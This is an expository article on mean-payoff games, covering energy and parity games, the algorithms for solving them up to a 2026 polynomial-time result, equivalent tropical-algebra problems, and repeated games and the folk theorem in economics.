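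Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski also considered infinite games whose positions form two compact spaces, where the players can move from any point of one space to any point of the other and the weights vary continuously. They observed that, for every ε > 0, each player has a positional strategy that comes within ε of the value, and asked whether the ε is necessary. For the vertex with infinitely many loops, adding a loop of weight 0, the missing limit, gives Max an optimal positional strategy.

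### Energy games

In an energy game, the weights charge and drain a battery, as in *The Multiple Dimensions of Mean Payoff Games*. Max starts with a credit *r* and wins if *r* plus the running total of the weights never falls below 0. The problem is to decide whether Max can win with some finite *r*.

On a finite graph, Max can win with some finite credit if and only if the mean-payoff value of the starting vertex is at least 0. For the "only if" direction, if the running total never falls below −r, then the running average after N steps is at least −r/N, which tends to 0, so the mean payoff is at least 0.

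For the other direction, suppose the value is at least 0, and let Max fix an optimal positional strategy. Delete the edges that Max does not use. The token can then reach no cycle with a negative total, since Min could otherwise go round it forever and hold the mean payoff below 0. *The complexity of mean payoff games using universal graphs* (2018) uses this test in general form, where a positional strategy secures a mean payoff of at least 0 exactly when it leaves no negative cycle. At any moment, the play so far consists of closed cycles, whose totals are at least 0, and at most n − 1 other edges, whose weights are at least −W. The running total therefore never falls below −(n − 1)W, so a credit of (n − 1)W is enough. Some games require this much credit, such as a path of n − 1 edges of weight −W that ends in a loop of weight 0.

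In the three-vertex game, this bound is 2 × 5 = 10, but Max needs a credit of only 3 at *b*, where Min can move to *c* along an edge of weight −3, and none at *a* or *c*. To test whether the value is at least 1, we subtract 1 from every weight. Max then needs a credit of 4 at *b* and still none at *a* or *c*. These credits are the negatives of the biases 0, −4 and 0. If we subtract 1.1 instead, the loop at *c* has weight −0.1, and no finite credit is enough.

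The equivalence holds for games on finite graphs, but not for individual plays. A play whose running total after *N* steps is about −√N has mean payoff 0 but eventually exhausts any initial credit. Max never needs such a play to achieve mean payoff 0 on a finite graph, but does on the infinite ladder, where every round trip has a total of −1 and climbing forever loses 1 per step. The ladder game therefore has value 0, but no initial credit is enough.

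Ohlmann (2026), in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games*, credits Brim and colleagues with the first formal statement of this connection. Almost all known algorithms for mean-payoff games work by finding the vertices where a finite credit is enough.

### Parity games

In a parity game, each vertex has a whole-number priority. Max wins a play if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and Min wins if it is odd. Computer scientists use these games to check whether a program satisfies a specification written in a temporal logic.

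We can turn any parity game on a finite graph into a mean-payoff game by giving every edge that leaves a vertex of priority *p* the weight (−n)ᵖ. Even priorities then have positive weights and odd ones negative weights, and each priority outweighs all the lower ones.

The total weight of a simple cycle is positive if its largest priority *p* is even, and negative if *p* is odd. If *p* is even and positive, the cycle contains an edge of weight nᵖ and at most n − 1 other edges, each of weight at least −nᵖ⁻¹. The total is therefore at least nᵖ − (n − 1)·nᵖ⁻¹ = nᵖ⁻¹, which is positive. If *p* is odd, the same calculation with the signs reversed gives a total of at most −nᵖ⁻¹. If *p* is 0, every edge has weight 1, so the total is positive.

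For example, let *u* and *v* have priority 1 and *y* have priority 2. Max owns *v*, and Min owns *u* and *y*. With n = 3, edges leaving *u* or *v* have weight −3, and edges leaving *y* have weight 9.

| Cycle | Largest priority | Total weight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| u → v → u | 1 | −6 | −3 |
| u → v → y → u | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| y → y | 2 | 9 | 9 |

At *v*, Max loses by moving to *u*, which gives the odd cycle. Max wins by moving to *y*, because Min can then only return to *u* or loop at *y*, and the largest priority is 2 in both cases. The mean-payoff game has value 1 from every vertex. Weights of −1 for odd priorities and 1 for even ones would give the wrong answer, since the winning cycle through *u*, *v* and *y* would have total weight −1.

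In general, Max wins the parity game exactly when the mean-payoff value is at least 0. Suppose it is, and let Max use an optimal positional strategy. Every cycle that the token can reach has a total of at least 0, so its largest priority is even. If the largest priority that occurred infinitely often were an odd number *c*, the token would keep returning to some vertex of priority *c* after its last visit to a higher priority. Between two such visits it would complete a simple cycle through that vertex whose largest priority is *c*, which is impossible. If the value is below 0, the same argument shows that Min wins.

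Parity games on finite graphs therefore have positional winning strategies too. Björklund and colleagues, who cite Anuj Puri's 1995 thesis for the reduction, call this a one-line consequence of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's 1979 theorem. Allen Emerson sketched the first proof for parity games in 1985, with a much longer argument. The weights in the reduction can be very large, however. With 20 vertices and a largest priority of 10, they reach 20¹⁰, about 10 trillion, which matters for algorithms whose running time depends on the size of the weights.

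Gimbert and Zielonka describe a game that includes both mean-payoff games and parity games. Each edge has a priority and a reward, and the score is the mean reward over the edges with the largest priority that occurs infinitely often. With a single priority, this is an ordinary mean-payoff game. If the reward is always 1 for priorities of one parity and 0 for the other, it is a parity game. Both players have optimal positional strategies here too.

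Mean-payoff and parity games differ on infinite graphs. Parity games with finitely many priorities keep their positional strategies there, as *Positional Determinacy of Games with Infinitely Many Priorities* recalls. If every whole number may be a priority, this remains true when the smallest recurring priority decides the winner, but not when the largest does. According to Gimbert and Zielonka, Thomas Colcombet and Damian Niwiński showed that any prefix-independent rule that scores every play 0 or 1 and always gives both players optimal positional strategies on infinite graphs is a parity condition.

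## Computing the value of a mean-payoff game

Both players have optimal positional strategies in a mean-payoff game on a finite graph, so we could find the values by comparing all pairs of positional strategies. This works only for small games. If Max owns 50 vertices with two outgoing edges each, Max alone has 2⁵⁰ positional strategies, about 10¹⁵. Zwick and Paterson (1996) asked whether an algorithm could solve these games in polynomial time. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives one. Below, the game has *n* vertices and *m* edges, and the weights are whole numbers between −W and W.

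### Short proofs for both players

The threshold problem is to decide whether the value of a given vertex is at least *t*. If it is, a positional strategy for Max can serve as proof. Once this strategy is fixed, only Min has choices left, and Min's best reply is to go to the reachable cycle with the lowest average weight and stay there. The strategy secures *t* exactly when this average is at least *t*.

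A graph can have exponentially many cycles, but we don't have to list them. In 1978 Richard Karp found a formula for the lowest average. Let D_k(v) be the smallest total weight of a walk with exactly *k* edges from the start to *v*. The lowest average of a reachable cycle is

min over v, max over k < n, of (Dₙ(v) − D_k(v))/(n − k),

where we leave out vertices and lengths for which no walk exists. Suppose that in the three-vertex game Max moves from *a* to *b* and loops at *c*. The smallest totals from *a* are:

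| Edges | To a | To b | To c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | – | 5 | – |
| 2 | 4 | – | 2 |
| 3 | – | 9 | 3 |

For *b* the formula gives (9 − 5)/2 = 2, and for *c* it gives (3 − 2)/1 = 1. The lowest average is 1, so the strategy guarantees a mean payoff of at least 1. Filling in the table takes about *n*·*m* operations.

If the value is below *t*, a positional strategy of Min proves it in the same way. The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers do. The threshold problem is in both classes. It is therefore unlikely to be among the hardest problems in NP, because NP and coNP would then be equal, which few researchers expect.

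Marcin Jurdziński showed in 1998 that we can even choose the proofs so that each answer has exactly one. Strategies don't work as such proofs, because a player may have several optimal ones. Chen, Li and Yannakakis point out in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) that the simplest argument uses discounting. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, we can answer the threshold question from the discounted values. These values are the only solution of Shapley's equation, so the list of them is the unique proof.

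An algorithm for the threshold problem can also find exact values by binary search. The value of a vertex is the average weight of a cycle with at most *n* edges, so it is a fraction between −W and W with a denominator of at most *n*. Two different fractions of this kind differ by at least 1/(n(n − 1)). Each threshold test halves the remaining interval, so about 35 tests are enough for 100 vertices and weights up to a million.

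### Value iteration

Zwick and Paterson's algorithm is value iteration with two players. In each row of the table, Max picks the edge with the largest sum of its weight and the next vertex's total from the row above, and Min picks the edge with the smallest. The three-vertex game gives:

| Steps | Total from a | Total from b | Total from c | Average from a | Average from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
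| 1 | 5 | −3 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | −2 | 2 | 2.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | 3 | 1.67 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.43 |

Over at most five steps, it is optimal for Max to loop at *a* with weight 0 and take the edge of weight 5 on the last step. Over longer horizons, Max does better by moving on to *c* and collecting 1 per step, and all totals then grow by 1 with each extra step.

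After *k* steps the average differs from the value by at most 2nW/k, because optimal positional strategies of the infinite game keep the total over *k* steps within 2(n − 1)W of *k* times the value, as we saw by deleting cycles.

To get the exact value, we run 4n³W steps. The error is then at most 1/(2n²), which is less than half the distance between any two possible values, so only one possible value lies within that error of the average. The three-vertex game needs 540 steps. The total from *b* is then 536 and the average is about 0.993, so the value is 1, the only fraction within 1/18 of the average with a denominator of at most 3. Each step processes each of the m edges once, so the calculation takes about 4n³mW operations.

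Algorithms like this are pseudopolynomial, because their running time grows with the size of the weights rather than the number of digits needed to write them. Suppose Max starts at a vertex with a loop of weight 0 and an edge of weight −1,000,000 to a second vertex, whose only edge is a loop of weight 1. The value is 1, but the best total from the start is 0 for every horizon of up to 1,000,001 steps. If the edge had weight −10,000,000, the best total would stay at 0 for about ten times as many steps.

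### From values to strategies

In a discounted game, the values give optimal strategies, since each player can choose any edge that attains the maximum or minimum in Shapley's equation. In a mean-payoff game, choosing edges that preserve the value may not be optimal. All three vertices of the example have value 1, and both of Max's edges at *a* lead to a vertex of value 1, but Max earns 0 by always taking the loop. One way to find an optimal strategy is to delete edges one at a time and recompute the values, leaving an edge out if the values stay the same. This takes at most one extra computation of the values per edge.

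Dorfman and Zwick proved that finding optimal strategies from known values is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors. Suppose we had a fast method that returns optimal strategies for any game in which every value is 0. Their reduction solves an arbitrary game with it:

1. Change the game so that all vertices have the same value as the best vertex of the original, an unknown number μ.
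2. Build a mirror image in which all vertices have value −μ.
3. Combine the two into a product game whose value is the average of μ and −μ, which is 0 whatever μ is.
4. Apply the method to the product game. The strategies it returns reveal μ, some of the vertices that have this value, and how to play there.
5. Remove those vertices and start again with the rest.

Even knowing an optimal strategy for one player doesn't make it easier to find one for the other. Suppose all values in a game are 0, and we add an edge from each of Min's vertices to a new vertex with a loop of weight 0. Always taking these edges is optimal for Min. But an optimal strategy for Max in the new game must also secure 0 if Min never takes them, so it is optimal in the original game too, and finding it is as hard as before. If we know the biases as well as the values, the problem is easy, because we can use the biases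 to identify the optimal edges.

### Energy levels and potentials

*Faster Algorithms for Mean Payoff Games* (Brim, Chaloupka and colleagues, 2011) gives a faster pseudopolynomial algorithm based on energy games, in which Max must keep an initial credit plus the sum of the weights so far from going negative. To test whether the value is at least *t*, the algorithm subtracts *t* from every weight and finds the vertices from which Max can do this with a finite initial credit. Every vertex starts with a credit of 0. An edge of weight *w* to a vertex with credit *c* requires a credit of *c* − *w*, or 0 if this is negative. Each of Max's vertices gets the smallest credit required by its outgoing edges, and each of Min's vertices gets the largest. The algorithm repeats this update until no credit changes, treating any credit above (n − 1)W as infinite.

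For *t* = 1 in the three-vertex game, a single round gives the same credits as before, 4 at *b* and 0 elsewhere. For *t* = 1.1, we first multiply the weights by 10 to make them integers. The loop at *c* then has weight −1, and the largest absolute weight is 51. The credit at *c* rises by 1 in each round and passes the limit of 102 in round 103, so the value is below 1.1. In general, each credit can rise about *n*·*W* times, and after each rise the algorithm rechecks the edges that lead to that vertex. Ohlmann gives the total as *n*·*m*·*W*·log *W* up to a constant factor, the best pseudopolynomial bound he knew of.

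According to *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration* (Loff and Skomra, 2026), the oldest algorithm for these games is the one Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan published in 1988. It gives every vertex a number, called a potential, and uses the potentials to adjust the weights just as we used the biases in the three-vertex game. This leaves the total weight of every cycle unchanged. The algorithm changes the potentials until the new weights make the winner obvious. The biases 0, −4 and 0 are suitable potentials for the three-vertex game, because with the new weights Max can collect at least 1 at every step.

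The 1988 algorithm takes at most about *m*·2^(n/2)·log *W* operations, a bound that hardly depends on the weights. Ignoring constant factors, for a game with 100 vertices, 300 edges and weights up to 1,000, the energy method's bound is about 3 × 10⁸ operations and the 1988 algorithm's is about 3 × 10¹⁸. With weights up to 10¹⁵, the energy method's bound is about 1.5 × 10²¹ and the 1988 algorithm's is about 1.7 × 10¹⁹.

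### Policy improvement

Howard's policy iteration also extends to two players. The algorithm keeps a positional strategy for Max, computes Min's best reply, and then switches Max's edges wherever this helps.

Björklund and Vorobyov (2007), in *A combinatorial strongly subexponential strategy improvement algorithm for mean payoff games*, measure progress by distances to a sink, where the game ends. They give each of Max's vertices an extra edge of weight 0 to this sink. Once Max has fixed a strategy, Min looks for the path to the sink with the smallest total weight, and Max tries to maximize this distance. If Min cannot reach the sink and every remaining cycle has a positive total weight, the distance is infinite and Max has a positive mean payoff.

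In the three-vertex game, Max starts by going to the sink from both *a* and *c*. The shortest distances to the sink are then 0 from *a* and *c* and −3 from *b*. Moving from *a* to *b* gives 5 − 3 = 2, and taking the loop at *c* gives 1 + 0 = 1. Both are better than 0, so Max switches at both vertices. No path then leads to the sink, and the two remaining cycles have positive totals, so all three values are positive.

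The order of the switches matters. Björklund and Vorobyov's algorithm sets aside a random edge, solves the smaller game and brings the edge back only if it would improve the result, much like a known randomised method for linear programming. The expected running time is at most 2^O(√(n log n))·log *W*, where O(...) stands for at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. This bound is subexponential, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

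For discounted games with discount factor β, Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010) proved in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* that policy iteration stops after at most about m/(1 − β)·log(n/(1 − β)) rounds. If β is constant, this bound is polynomial in the size of the graph and does not depend on the weights, so the algorithm is strongly polynomial. But solving a mean-payoff game as a discounted game can require a β very close to 1, which makes the bound very large.

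### Weights with random noise

In practice, policy iteration usually stops after a few rounds, although it takes exponential time on some specially constructed games. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed smoothed analysis in 2004 to explain this kind of discrepancy for the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. An adversary chooses the graph and weights between −1 and 1, and independent random noise then changes each weight slightly. An algorithm runs in smoothed polynomial time if its running time on the changed game is polynomial in the size of the graph and in 1/ρ, where ρ measures the amount of noise.

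Noise helps in the earlier example of the player who can lose 1,000,000 to reach a loop of weight 1. Scaled to the range from −1 to 1, the loss is 1 and the two loops differ by only 0.000001 per step, so the player needs a million steps to recover the loss. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically makes the loops differ by about 0.01 per step, in one direction or the other, so the better choice becomes clear after about a hundred steps.

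Loff and Skomra turn this idea into a condition number, which measures how hard a game is to solve. They show that, with high probability, a game with noise is well-conditioned, and that a discount factor only moderately close to 1 then gives the same optimal strategies as the mean payoff. Policy iteration finds these strategies in polynomial time. A similar claim from 2011 was wrong and was retracted. In 2024 Loff and Skomra proved the result for graphs on which all vertices have the same value whatever the weights. In October 2026 they and, independently, Asadi and colleagues extended it to all graphs.

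Asadi and colleagues also bound the expected running time. A high-probability bound still allows an algorithm to take exponentially long on rare draws of the noise, which can dominate the average, and the algorithm cannot restart with new noise because the noise is part of its input. They note that policy iteration has no such guarantee for games with chance moves. An earlier lower bound shows that its smoothed running time can be more than polynomial even with a single player.

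### Fixed points in many dimensions

Smoothed analysis does not bound the running time on the hardest games. In March 2026 Ohlmann wrote that there was still no known deterministic subexponential algorithm for mean-payoff games, despite decades of effort. He proposed a recursive algorithm that treats both players alike and thought it might be subexponential, but left the proof for later work. A deterministic subexponential algorithm later came from work on a more general problem.

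For a discounted game, Shapley's equation defines a map *f* that turns any list of guesses, one for each vertex, into a new list. This map is a contraction in the max norm, which means it brings any two lists closer together. The distance between two lists is their largest difference at any vertex. The list of values is the fixed point of *f*, the only list that *f* leaves unchanged. Shapley's method applies *f* repeatedly, which is impractically slow when β is extremely close to 1.

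A search can do better. We pick a point *c* and compute f(c). The fixed point must be closer to f(c) than to *c*, so we can discard a large part of the space around *c*, on the side away from f(c). Chen, Li and Yannakakis had proved that some choice of *c* always removes at least half of the remaining volume. The number of points to try therefore grows in proportion to *d*·log(1/ε), where *d* is the number of dimensions and ε the permitted error. But their method found each *c* by brute force, which takes about (1/ε)ᵈ operations, or 10³⁰ for ten dimensions and ε = 0.001.

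In *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions*, Feodorov and Haslebacher (2026) used a point that removes only a fraction 1/(4d) of the volume but is much faster to find. Their running time is still exponential in *d*, but they combined the method with a decomposition theorem by Chen and colleagues, which splits the coordinates into two groups. An outer search proposes values for one group, and an inner search holds these fixed, finds matching values for the other group, and uses *f* to answer the outer search.

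The difficulty is making the answers consistent with a single map that never increases distances. Chen and colleagues ensure this by keeping each inner solution close enough to all earlier ones. In the max norm, each of these conditions restricts the solution to a box with sides parallel to the axes. Such boxes always have a point in common if every two of them overlap, so a suitable inner solution always exists.

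Feodorov and Haslebacher split *d* coordinates into about √d groups of √d each. Searching one group takes time exponential only in its size, and the numbers of points tried in different groups multiply, so the final exponent is about √d·log *d* instead of *d*. Chen and colleagues credit them with the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for mean-payoff games and simple stochastic games, in which Max tries to reach a target vertex, Min tries to prevent it, and chance moves the token at some vertices.

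Parity games have had a quasipolynomial algorithm since 2017, but Dorfman and Zwick observe that its techniques brought no significant improvement for mean-payoff games. On September 25 OpenAI released a manuscript with a quasipolynomial algorithm for deterministic mean-payoff games. Another manuscript, from October 5, covers turn-based games with chance moves. Lu and colleagues report that its algorithm finds the vertices with nonnegative values in 2^O((log L)²) operations, where *L* is the length of the input. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists both among the results of an unreleased OpenAI model.

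*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) obtained a quasipolynomial bound at about the same time. OpenAI's algorithms rely on the fact that raising the numbers at some vertices never lowers the result of Shapley's equation anywhere. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm does not need this property, so it works for every contraction in the max norm.

The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point. In every round, for each dimension, it moves one of the two opposite faces inward by an eighth of the side length, so 156 rounds shrink the side from 1 to below 10⁻⁹. To avoid cutting off the fixed point, it must recognise when the point is close to a face. It first splits the coordinates into two halves and solves a smaller problem for each, which gives tests that are reliable only at extremely short distances. It then combines many of these weak tests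 by a weighted majority vote, a machine-learning technique called boosting.

The exponent in the running time is of order (log *d*)². With base-2 logarithms and no constant factors, this is 100 for 1,024 dimensions, compared with 320 for √d·log *d*. For about a million dimensions, the values are 400 and 20,480.

### A polynomial algorithm

Lu and colleagues reached polynomial time for deterministic games in November 2026. They solve a discounted game by improving a policy for each player at the same time. Fixing Max's policy and letting Min reply as well as possible gives a lower guarantee for every vertex. Fixing Min's policy gives an upper guarantee, and the true values lie in between. Each round cuts the largest gap between the two guarantees at least in half:

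1. Take the midpoint between the two guarantees at every vertex, and let *H* be a quarter of the largest gap.
2. For every edge from *u* to *v*, compute its offset, which is the weight plus β times the midpoint of *v*, minus the midpoint of *u*.
3. Find a correction between −*H* and *H* for every vertex. It must equal the best sum of an edge's offset and the correction at the next vertex, cut off at −*H* and *H*.
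4. The midpoint plus the correction, minus or plus *H*, gives a new lower and a new upper bound. Wherever a new bound is better than a player's old guarantee at one of that player's own vertices, switch to the edge that was best in step 3.

In the three-vertex game with β = 0.9, the true discounted sums from *a*, *b* and *c* are 10.4, 6 and 10. Max starts with the loop at *a* and the edge from *c* to *a*, and Min starts with the edge from *b* to *a*.

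| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower guarantee | 0 | −6.6 | −4 |
| Upper guarantee | 21.6 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Midpoint | 10.8 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Correction | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| New lower bound | 6.5 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| New upper bound | 19.1 | 14.7 | 18.2 |

The largest gap is 25.0, at *b*, so *H* is about 6.3. The lower bounds at *a* and *c* have risen, so Max switches to the edge from *a* to *b* and to the loop at *c*. The upper bound at *b* has fallen, so Min switches to the edge from *b* to *c*. These policies are optimal, and both guarantees equal the true values after one round.

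In general, the new policies do at least as well as the new bounds, which are 2*H* apart, half the old gap. At a vertex where the new lower bound improves on Max's old guarantee, the next weight plus β times the bound at the next vertex is at least the bound at the current vertex, whatever Min does. Max can therefore secure the bound by following the new policy.

Halving alone would never bring the gap to 0, but the guarantees come from pairs of positional strategies, so the gap can have only certain sizes. Lu and colleagues show that these sizes fall into at most *m*·*n*·(*n* + 1) ranges, which is 72 for the three-vertex game. Within one range, the largest and smallest sizes differ by a factor whose logarithm is polynomial in the size of the graph. The gap can therefore stay in a range for only polynomially many rounds of halving, and once it has left all the ranges it must be 0. The number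 of rounds depends on neither the weights nor β.

The hard part is step 3, which requires finding a fixed point of a map that never increases distances in the max norm but need not reduce them. Lu and colleagues first replace the offsets with shorter numbers that lead to the same comparisons. They then search for an approximate fixed point and use linear programming to turn it into an exact one.

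The search is adapted from *Strongly polynomial linear programming*, an OpenAI manuscript of November 24. It uses the fact that a contraction always moves the coordinate with the largest error in the right direction, although we don't know which coordinate that is. For example, if the fixed point is (0.5, 0.5) and we try (0.9, 0.6), the largest error is 0.4, so both coordinates of the image are less than 0.4 away from 0.5. The first coordinate must therefore fall toward 0.5, but the second may rise to 0.8, which is the wrong direction. The same fact helps with maps that never increase distances, because shrinking such a map slightly makes it a contraction.

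OpenAI's method works with this limited information by maintaining a huge collection of weighted guesses, each about a few coordinates. It repeatedly proposes the point that best balances the weighted guesses, then increases the weights of the guesses that the observed directions support. The collection is too large to list, but the algorithm can store guesses that behave alike as one group. The total running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of digits of accuracy.

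The result is purely theoretical in this form. The number of points that the search tries grows like the 60th power of the number of dimensions. With the constants in the proof, even a game with three vertices would require more than 10⁵¹ points.

To return to mean payoff, the algorithm computes a discount factor so close to 1 that a pair of strategies optimal for the discounted game is also optimal for the long-run average. It outputs strategies as well as values, so it also solves the problems that Dorfman and Zwick showed to be equivalent, such as finding strategies from known values.

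### Games with chance

Lu and colleagues extend the algorithm to games with *k* random vertices, where chance picks the next edge with fixed probabilities. If there is one random vertex, we replace it with an end point worth *x*, which makes the game deterministic. The right *x* equals the average outcome of the original random move. When *x* increases, this average increases by less, so exactly one *x* meets this condition.

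Lu and colleagues then run the deterministic algorithm without knowing *x*. Every number that depends on *x* has the form *a*·*x* + *b*, so comparing two numbers only requires knowing whether *x* is above or below some known number *y*. They test this by solving the deterministic game with the end point worth *y* and checking whether the average outcome is above or below *y*. Since each comparison in one run requires another complete run, each random vertex roughly squares the running time. With *k* random vertices, the running time is N^O(2ᵏ), where *N* = 2 + *n* + *m*, which is polynomial for any fixed *k*.

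Small numbers no longer make the games easy when the number of random vertices is unlimited. Gurvich and Miltersen proved in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (2008) that solving stochastic mean-payoff games is equally hard, up to polynomial factors, whether we write a number such as 1,000 with four digits or as a thousand strokes. Both versions are as hard as simple stochastic games. One reason is that a few random vertices can turn small numbers into extreme ones, as in the lottery with five draws.

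Soleymani and Farina wrote in October that a polynomial algorithm for contractions in the max norm would settle the complexity of simple stochastic games. Through known reductions, it would also give polynomial algorithms for stochastic mean-payoff and parity games. Lu and colleagues' paper contains a lemma of this kind, which states that an approximate fixed point of any map of a cube into itself that never increases distances in the max norm can be found in time polynomial in the number of dimensions and digits of accuracy. They use the lemma only to solve deterministic games and do not draw the conclusion about stochastic ones. For games with any number of random vertices, they cite OpenAI's quasipolynomial bound.

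### Equivalent problems

Several other problems are equivalent to deterministic mean-payoff games, so a polynomial algorithm for one would give a polynomial algorithm for the others. Soleymani and Farina list energy games, tropical linear feasibility, tropical linear regression and max-atom satisfiability. In tropical algebra, the "sum" of two numbers is the larger of them, and their "product" is their ordinary sum. A tropical linear inequality therefore compares two expressions such as max(x + 3, y − 1), and the feasibility problem is to decide whether a set of these inequalities has a solution.

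To see the connection, we can write the test "is every value in the three-vertex game at least *t*?" as a set of inequalities with one unknown for each vertex:

- x_a ≤ max(x_a − t, x_b + 5 − t)
- x_b ≤ x_a − 1 − t
- x_b ≤ x_c − 3 − t
- x_c ≤ max(x_c + 1 − t, x_a − 4 − t)

Each of Max's vertices has one inequality, with a maximum over its edges, because Max needs only one good edge there, while each of Min's edges has its own inequality because Min can choose any of them. For *t* = 1, the biases 0, −4 and 0 are a solution. For *t* = 1.1, the first inequality requires x_a ≤ x_b + 3.9, the third x_b ≤ x_c − 4.1 and the last x_c ≤ x_a − 5.1. Together they give x_a ≤ x_a − 5.3, so there is no solution.

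A max-atom constraint has the form x ≤ max(y, z) + c for a constant *c*. If we introduce an extra unknown for each of Max's edges, all the inequalities above take this form. Mean-payoff games are also equivalent to some scheduling problems in which certain jobs must wait until several others have all finished, and other jobs can start as soon as one of several has finished.

Solving parity games and checking programs against specifications in a logic called the modal μ-calculus both reduce to solving mean-payoff games, so both problems now have polynomial algorithms too. The reduction produces enormous weights, which made it useless with pseudopolynomial methods, but the number of operations in Lu and colleagues' algorithm does not depend on the size of the weights.

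## Repeated games in economics

In mean-payoff games on finite graphs, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the limsup and liminf averages give the same value. Economists also average payoffs over infinite play, but the people or firms in their models usually have partly shared interests. Their basic model is a *repeated game*, in which the players face the same choices at every step and can react to the others' past behavior.

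### Which payoffs are possible

A repeated game is built on an ordinary game, called the *stage game*, with finitely many players and moves. At every step all players move at once, then see all the moves. Each player's score is the long-run average of their own payoffs, which economists call the "limit of means". The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

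| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A pair of payoffs is *feasible* if it is a weighted average of the four pairs in the table, with weights given by how often each combination of moves occurs. A pair is *individually rational* if each player gets at least their minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player replies as well as possible. Here the minmax payoff is 1 for both players, because a player who always defects gets at least 1, and an opponent who always defects holds them to at most 1. The feasible and individually rational pairs form a quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (1, 11/3), (3, 3) and (11/3, 1).

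### Retaliation

In a single round, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1 each. If they repeat the game a known number of times, both still defect in every round. They defect in the last round whatever happened before, so cooperating in the second-to-last round can't win later cooperation, and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

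Without a last round, the players can threaten each other. Suppose each player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 per step, and a player who defects gets 4 once and 1 from then on. With discount factor β, defecting is worth 4(1 − β) + β = 4 − 3β, which is at most 3 when β is at least 1/3. For example, defecting is worth 3.4 at β = 0.2 and 1.3 at β = 0.9.

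A player who maximises the average needs no such threshold, since the stream 4, 1, 1, 1, ... averages 1. Even if the first defection gave a payoff of a million, the average would still be 1, whereas a discounting player would cooperate only if β were above about 0.999998.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem states that the equilibrium payoffs of a repeated game with average payoffs are exactly the feasible and individually rational payoffs of the stage game. It got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1992) proves it in two parts.

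Every equilibrium payoff satisfies the conditions. The running averages are always weighted averages of entries in the table, and so is their limit. Each player can earn at least the minmax payoff on average by playing the best reply to the others' strategies at every step, so a player who got less would switch to these replies.

For the converse, the players agree on a sequence of moves that produces the target payoffs and punish anyone who departs from it. To reach (10/3, 2) in the prisoner's dilemma, they repeat a three-step cycle in which both cooperate twice and then player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. Player 2 could earn 1 instead of 0 in the third step by defecting, but player 1 would then defect forever and player 2's average would fall from 2 to 1. If a target is not the average of any finite cycle, the players use longer and longer cycles whose averages approach it.

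The agreed sequence contains no randomness, so everyone notices a departure immediately. The punishment may require random moves, but by the law of large numbers, even the limsup of the offender's average payoffs is at most the minmax payoff with probability 1. The theorem therefore holds whether we judge departures by the limsup or the liminf.

For most games, very patient discounting players can come close to the same payoffs. Sorin describes an exception, due to Françoise Forges, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the coins match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. A third player, who has no moves, gets 1 when both show tails. With average payoffs, player 1 can always show tails while player 2 alternates between tails and heads, so all three get 1/2. If player 2 breaks the pattern to win an extra round, player 1 switches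 to random choices, and player 2's average is still 1/2.

With discounting, this agreement fails for every β below 1. From any point on, players 1 and 2 can each secure 1/2, and their payoffs add up to 1, so each expects exactly 1/2 from the future. No later reward or punishment can therefore make up for losing the current round. Both have to choose at random in every round, and player 3 gets only 1/4.

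### Threats that players would carry out

In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) uses a simpler game to explain when a threat is believable. Rowena decides how to divide some money, and Colin either accepts the division or punishes her by cancelling it. Rowena's payoff is listed first.

| | Colin accepts | Colin punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena divides evenly | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Rowena divides greedily | 100, 1 | 0, 0 |

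If they play once, Rowena divides greedily and Colin accepts. In the repeated game, Colin can threaten to punish forever if Rowena is ever greedy. An even division at every step is then an equilibrium for average payoffs, and for discounted payoffs if β is at least 0.9. But if Rowena is greedy anyway, carrying out the threat gives Colin 0 forever, while accepting would give him at least 1 per step. In a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, the strategies must also form an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that never occur when both players follow their strategies.

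Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1976 that every feasible and individually rational payoff is the payoff of a subgame-perfect equilibrium when players maximise their average payoffs. Ariel Rubinstein proved a similar result independently, and neither proof appeared in print until 1994. In *Long-term competition* (1994), Aumann and Shapley were interested in models of lasting rivalry between nations, where the possible actions stay the same while the balance of power shifts.

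The players can reach these payoffs by punishing for a limited time. Suppose Colin answers each greedy division with ten steps of punishment, after which both return to the even division. Rowena earns 100 over these eleven steps instead of 110, and if she keeps making greedy divisions, her average is about 9.1. The punishment lowers Colin's total payoff by at most 100, which doesn't affect his long-run average, so he has no reason to skip it. Rowena therefore has to take the threat seriously.

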